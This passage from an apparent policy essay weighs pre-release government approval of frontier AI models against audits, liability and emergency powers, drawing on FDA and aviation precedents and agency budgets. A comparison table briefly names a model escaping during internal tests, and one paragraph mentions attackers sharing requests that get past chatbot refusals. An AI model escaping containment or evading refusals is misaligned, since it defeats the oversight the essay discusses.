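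Testing is the hardest problem. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber skills and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Testers can also examine the wrong version. Mowshowitz notes in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the early version of Mythos Preview the institute first reviewed differed substantially in ability from the final one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that an early version of the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The plausible range was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because METR had nearly run out of sufficiently hard tasks.

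Giving up approval would not avoid this problem, since auditors, insurers and courts would rely on the same tests. But approval may also lead customers to treat a government clearance as proof that a model is safe and check less for themselves.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has made the charge of regulatory capture for more than a year. In October 2025, after Anthropic supported California's SB 53, he accused it of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering," according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a more specific reply to Amodei's plan of November 30, 2026, he wrote that its burdens are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially if they sell a single model family, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

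How far he is right depends on where a law sets its threshold. If a review cost the developer $5 million, it would add half a percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but would cost 25 times as much as a $200,000 custom model. Most of the federal proposals cover only the largest models or companies, so the owner of the custom model would pay nothing. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. The exemption has a drawback, though, because AI safety advocates have long worried, as VandeHei and Allen point out, about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

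A start-up that grows into the covered group still has to pay just as it is trying to catch up. Khan compares the duties in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth at that point, and notes that OpenAI did not specify the threshold or who would pay. If the government paid for the testing, that would remove much of Sacks's objection.

*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece that supports Sacks, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning. In 40 years the board never approved a new major airline (then called a trunk carrier). But its job included deciding whether the public needed another airline. A safety reviewer has no reason to consider whether the public needs another AI system, and a law could prohibit reviewers from doing so.

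Companies could also capture a regulator by influencing its tests, which is harder to notice. Khan warns that a neutral law would in effect be an industry regime if industry wrote the benchmarks used to apply it. The agency would also have to hire people from the laboratories, since few others know how to test frontier models. Khan proposes ordinary remedies: published methods, independent validation, final authorship of the benchmarks by the public body, and rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

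Sacks doubts that the outside evaluators are independent. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he described METR as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." Hatheway, who admires METR's work, reports that METR receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with. These credits create a dependence on the laboratories, but they are not evidence that METR has softened a finding.

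Sacks also fears that politicians would control the companies. After the November elections he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department and refuse approval until developers dealt with "disinformation and misinformation," according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Safeguards against capture would not help much in that case, but a closed list of harms that justify a refusal, with a quick appeal to a court, would help more.

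The events of June make his position harder to defend. The same account reports that Sacks made the administration's case the day after Commerce cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5. That order was less predictable than anything in the bills. The White House had already made a similar intervention in the spring, when it asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." Even if an approval law is rejected, developers might still need approval from officials who have no rules to follow.

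### What drug regulators' two errors have cost

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a helpful one. Researchers have measured both errors for decades, mostly by comparing periods before and after Congress changed the law.

American drug review began with a 1938 law that gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly outside the United States, Congress responded in 1962 by extending the deadline to 180 days and requiring clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

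The economist Sam Peltzman studied that change in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments. Companies introduced about 40 new chemical entities a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the eight years after it. Peltzman found little sign that the law had reduced the share of ineffective drugs, and concluded that patients had lost more from having fewer new drugs than they had gained from protection.

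But drug research was slowing elsewhere too. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, American regulation explains a further halving, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the full sixfold fall.

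To speed up reviews, a 1992 law had drug companies pay fees that the FDA used to hire reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner was worth up to 310,000 life-years. To get an upper limit for the harm, they attributed to the law all the life-years lost to drugs submitted under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons, about 56,000. Even their lowest estimate of the gain was more than twice that.

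In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the deadline group, and the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed some of the data. Difficult drugs also take longer to review, which could account for part of the difference.

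The two studies of the 1992 law are compatible. Faster review may have helped patients overall while hurried decisions at the deadline let some bad drugs through. This is a reason to fund enough reviewers at an AI authority before imposing a short deadline. An agency that met every deadline could look efficient while making more mistakes in the last week of each review.

### Salvador's scheme and the limits of the comparison

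Salvador takes aviation rather than medicine as the main model. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first need a Training Authorization, based on its timetable, its forecast of the model's abilities and its security measures. While the regulator monitored training, the two sides would draw up a list of conditions for release, called a Certification Basis, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would verify them. If the model passed, the developer would receive a deployment card setting out how it could release the model, along with continuing duties.

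The scheme would deal with several weaknesses of review at release. Officials would be familiar with the model for months before deciding, and the developer would know the conditions before it had spent most of its money. But the conditions would be hard to write. An aircraft regulator can require a wing to withstand one and a half times the heaviest load it should ever meet, but nobody can yet specify a similar margin for deception or for help with biological weapons. Salvador lists writing the conditions among five major challenges, along with designing reliable experiments, catching companies that use a model internally without permission, the crudeness of compute thresholds, and the burden on innovation.

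Salvador supports the choice of aviation by citing its safety record. As of 2024, American commercial aviation had recorded two deaths since 2010. That count excluded the two Boeing 737 Max crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees. Approval protects people much less when the agency depends on the company for expertise, as AI agencies do from the start.

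Carpenter, co-author of the deadline study, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval modeled simply on drug law fits frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define. The possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign them probabilities, and they may spread from one system or user to others. Responsibility is also divided among the companies that train, adapt or sell a model. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval outright, and they suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules and better tests first.

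Drug trials also measure a different kind of risk from chatbot safety tests. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a certain side effect, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because the 95 percent upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients. The same limit applies if a chatbot correctly refuses 3,000 dangerous requests, so a million attempts could still produce up to 1,000 successful attacks. The number could be much higher in practice, since attackers will repeat and share any request that works.

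In one respect, the case for approval is stronger for AI than for drugs. A patient who takes a risky drug hopes to benefit from it and can discuss the risk with a doctor. When an AI-assisted attack disables a hospital's computers, the people who depend on the hospital never chose to use the model, and the customer who did may have no reason to care about the harm to them.

### Staff, budgets and the number of releases

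CAISI, the American agency that would probably do the testing, is small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million this year, counting half of a two-year government loan. The administration recently renamed the center, which has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its evaluations.

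| Authority | Staff | Money | Power before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | Under a third of the British institute's | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from the loan | None |
| AI Office, European Union | 145, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance | Part of the Commission's budget | No approval power |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | None |

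CAISI has problems besides funding. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but that its findings had little influence on the decision. The companies' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British government announced in October that it would invest another £120 million in the institute (AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

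The European AI Office has the strongest legal powers but a modest team. The staff figures in the table come from Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), which also reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget. Eight think tanks want 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Hiring is slow, partly because EU salaries cannot compete with those at AI companies (Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*). tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the unit in charge of the most advanced models had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

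The number of releases these agencies would face can be estimated from recent launches. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made at least six notable launches: Mythos Preview, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, GPT-5.6, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2. That is a rate of about four or five per company per year. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so if the others kept the same pace, an authority would receive around 22 filings a year. Counting internal deployments or Chinese models would raise the estimate.

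With 22 filings, CAISI could spend about $700,000 on each if it did nothing else, or about $4.5 million if it had $100 million. The 38 people on the EU's safety team could give each about 1.7 person-years of work. If every review took 30 days, fewer than two would be open at a time on average, which a team of that size could probably manage. If every review took 90 days, about five or six would be open. But filings would sometimes bunch together. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out within three days of each other, and both reviews would have needed the same few specialists.

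A well-funded agency could review a few dozen models a year, but CAISI at its present size could not do so thoroughly, so limited capacity is a stronger objection to requiring approval now than to requiring it in principle. Hiring more testers would not settle how to act on the results. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An authority that refused every model with a major gap would approve none of them, so someone would have to decide which gaps are acceptable to the public.

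### Alternatives to approval

Not everyone who wants binding rules wants prior approval. In a letter to the Senate on September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, called for compulsory independent audits and mandatory safety standards set by the government instead of by AI companies, and asked Congress to leave states free to go further. They wanted more examination of models before internal and external deployment, but did not ask that each release require official approval. Congress could meet most of their requests by setting standards, requiring audits and penalizing companies that fell short.

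The table compares approval with the main alternatives on four kinds of harm.

| Approach | Hosted model helps make a pathogen | Developer publishes dangerous weights | Model escapes during internal tests | Thousands of small frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Prevents it if the tests find the danger | Prevents it if the tests find the danger | Comes too late | Probably misses them |
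| Rules for companies | Depends on the company's safeguards | Depends on the company's decision process | Can require containment | Can require monitoring |
| Independent audits | May find weak safeguards | May come after publication | Can check containment | Can check monitoring |
| Liability | Pays some victims afterwards | Pays some victims, if they can trace the cause | Victims can sue | Works fairly well |
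| Emergency halt | Limits further harm | Comes too late | Works only if the law covers internal models | Harm may be too small to trigger it |

Rules for companies cover what happens before release, where prior approval is weakest. A company-wide duty to secure weights and contain tests applies every day and does not depend on defining what counts as a new model. Like a company charter, though, it gives officials little information about the next model. The original FRONTIER Act combined such duties with audits and reserved the heaviest duties for very large developers, so most start-ups would have been exempt from those.

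*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator newsletter Amuse on X, argues that a shortage of auditors has the same effect as a ban if only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months. An audit requirement could then delay companies as much as an approval rule would, even if no official had decided to refuse a model. Khan doubts that about five laboratories need a private audit industry. Government testers might start sooner, would not depend on fees from the companies they assess, and could use classified information. If Congress does choose private auditors, she favors rotating them and having someone other than the company select them.

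Sacks prefers liability and market pressure. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI already face enormous claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers punish models that behave unpredictably. Townhall adds that liability scales with what a product does, while an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Liability also covers small models that would fall below any threshold, and requires no government testers.

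Liability works badly for the largest harms. If a model contributed to an epidemic that cost $1 trillion and its developer was worth $100 billion, the developer could pay for at most a tenth of the damage. A company that cared only about money would then take too little care, even if it judged the risk perfectly. Victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan leaves other basic questions open, such as what standard of care developers owe, who may sue, and whether following the rules protects a company in court. If following the rules did protect companies, a weak standard would shield developers from the lawsuits that Sacks relies on.

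Emergency powers place almost no burden on honest developers until an official uses them. The European Commission can now order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it finds a serious risk. Such an order can limit the damage from a hosted model, but someone has to notice the harm first. Officials would also need experts on call who could judge within hours whether a reported flaw was serious. Those experts could do this much better if they had tested the model before its release.
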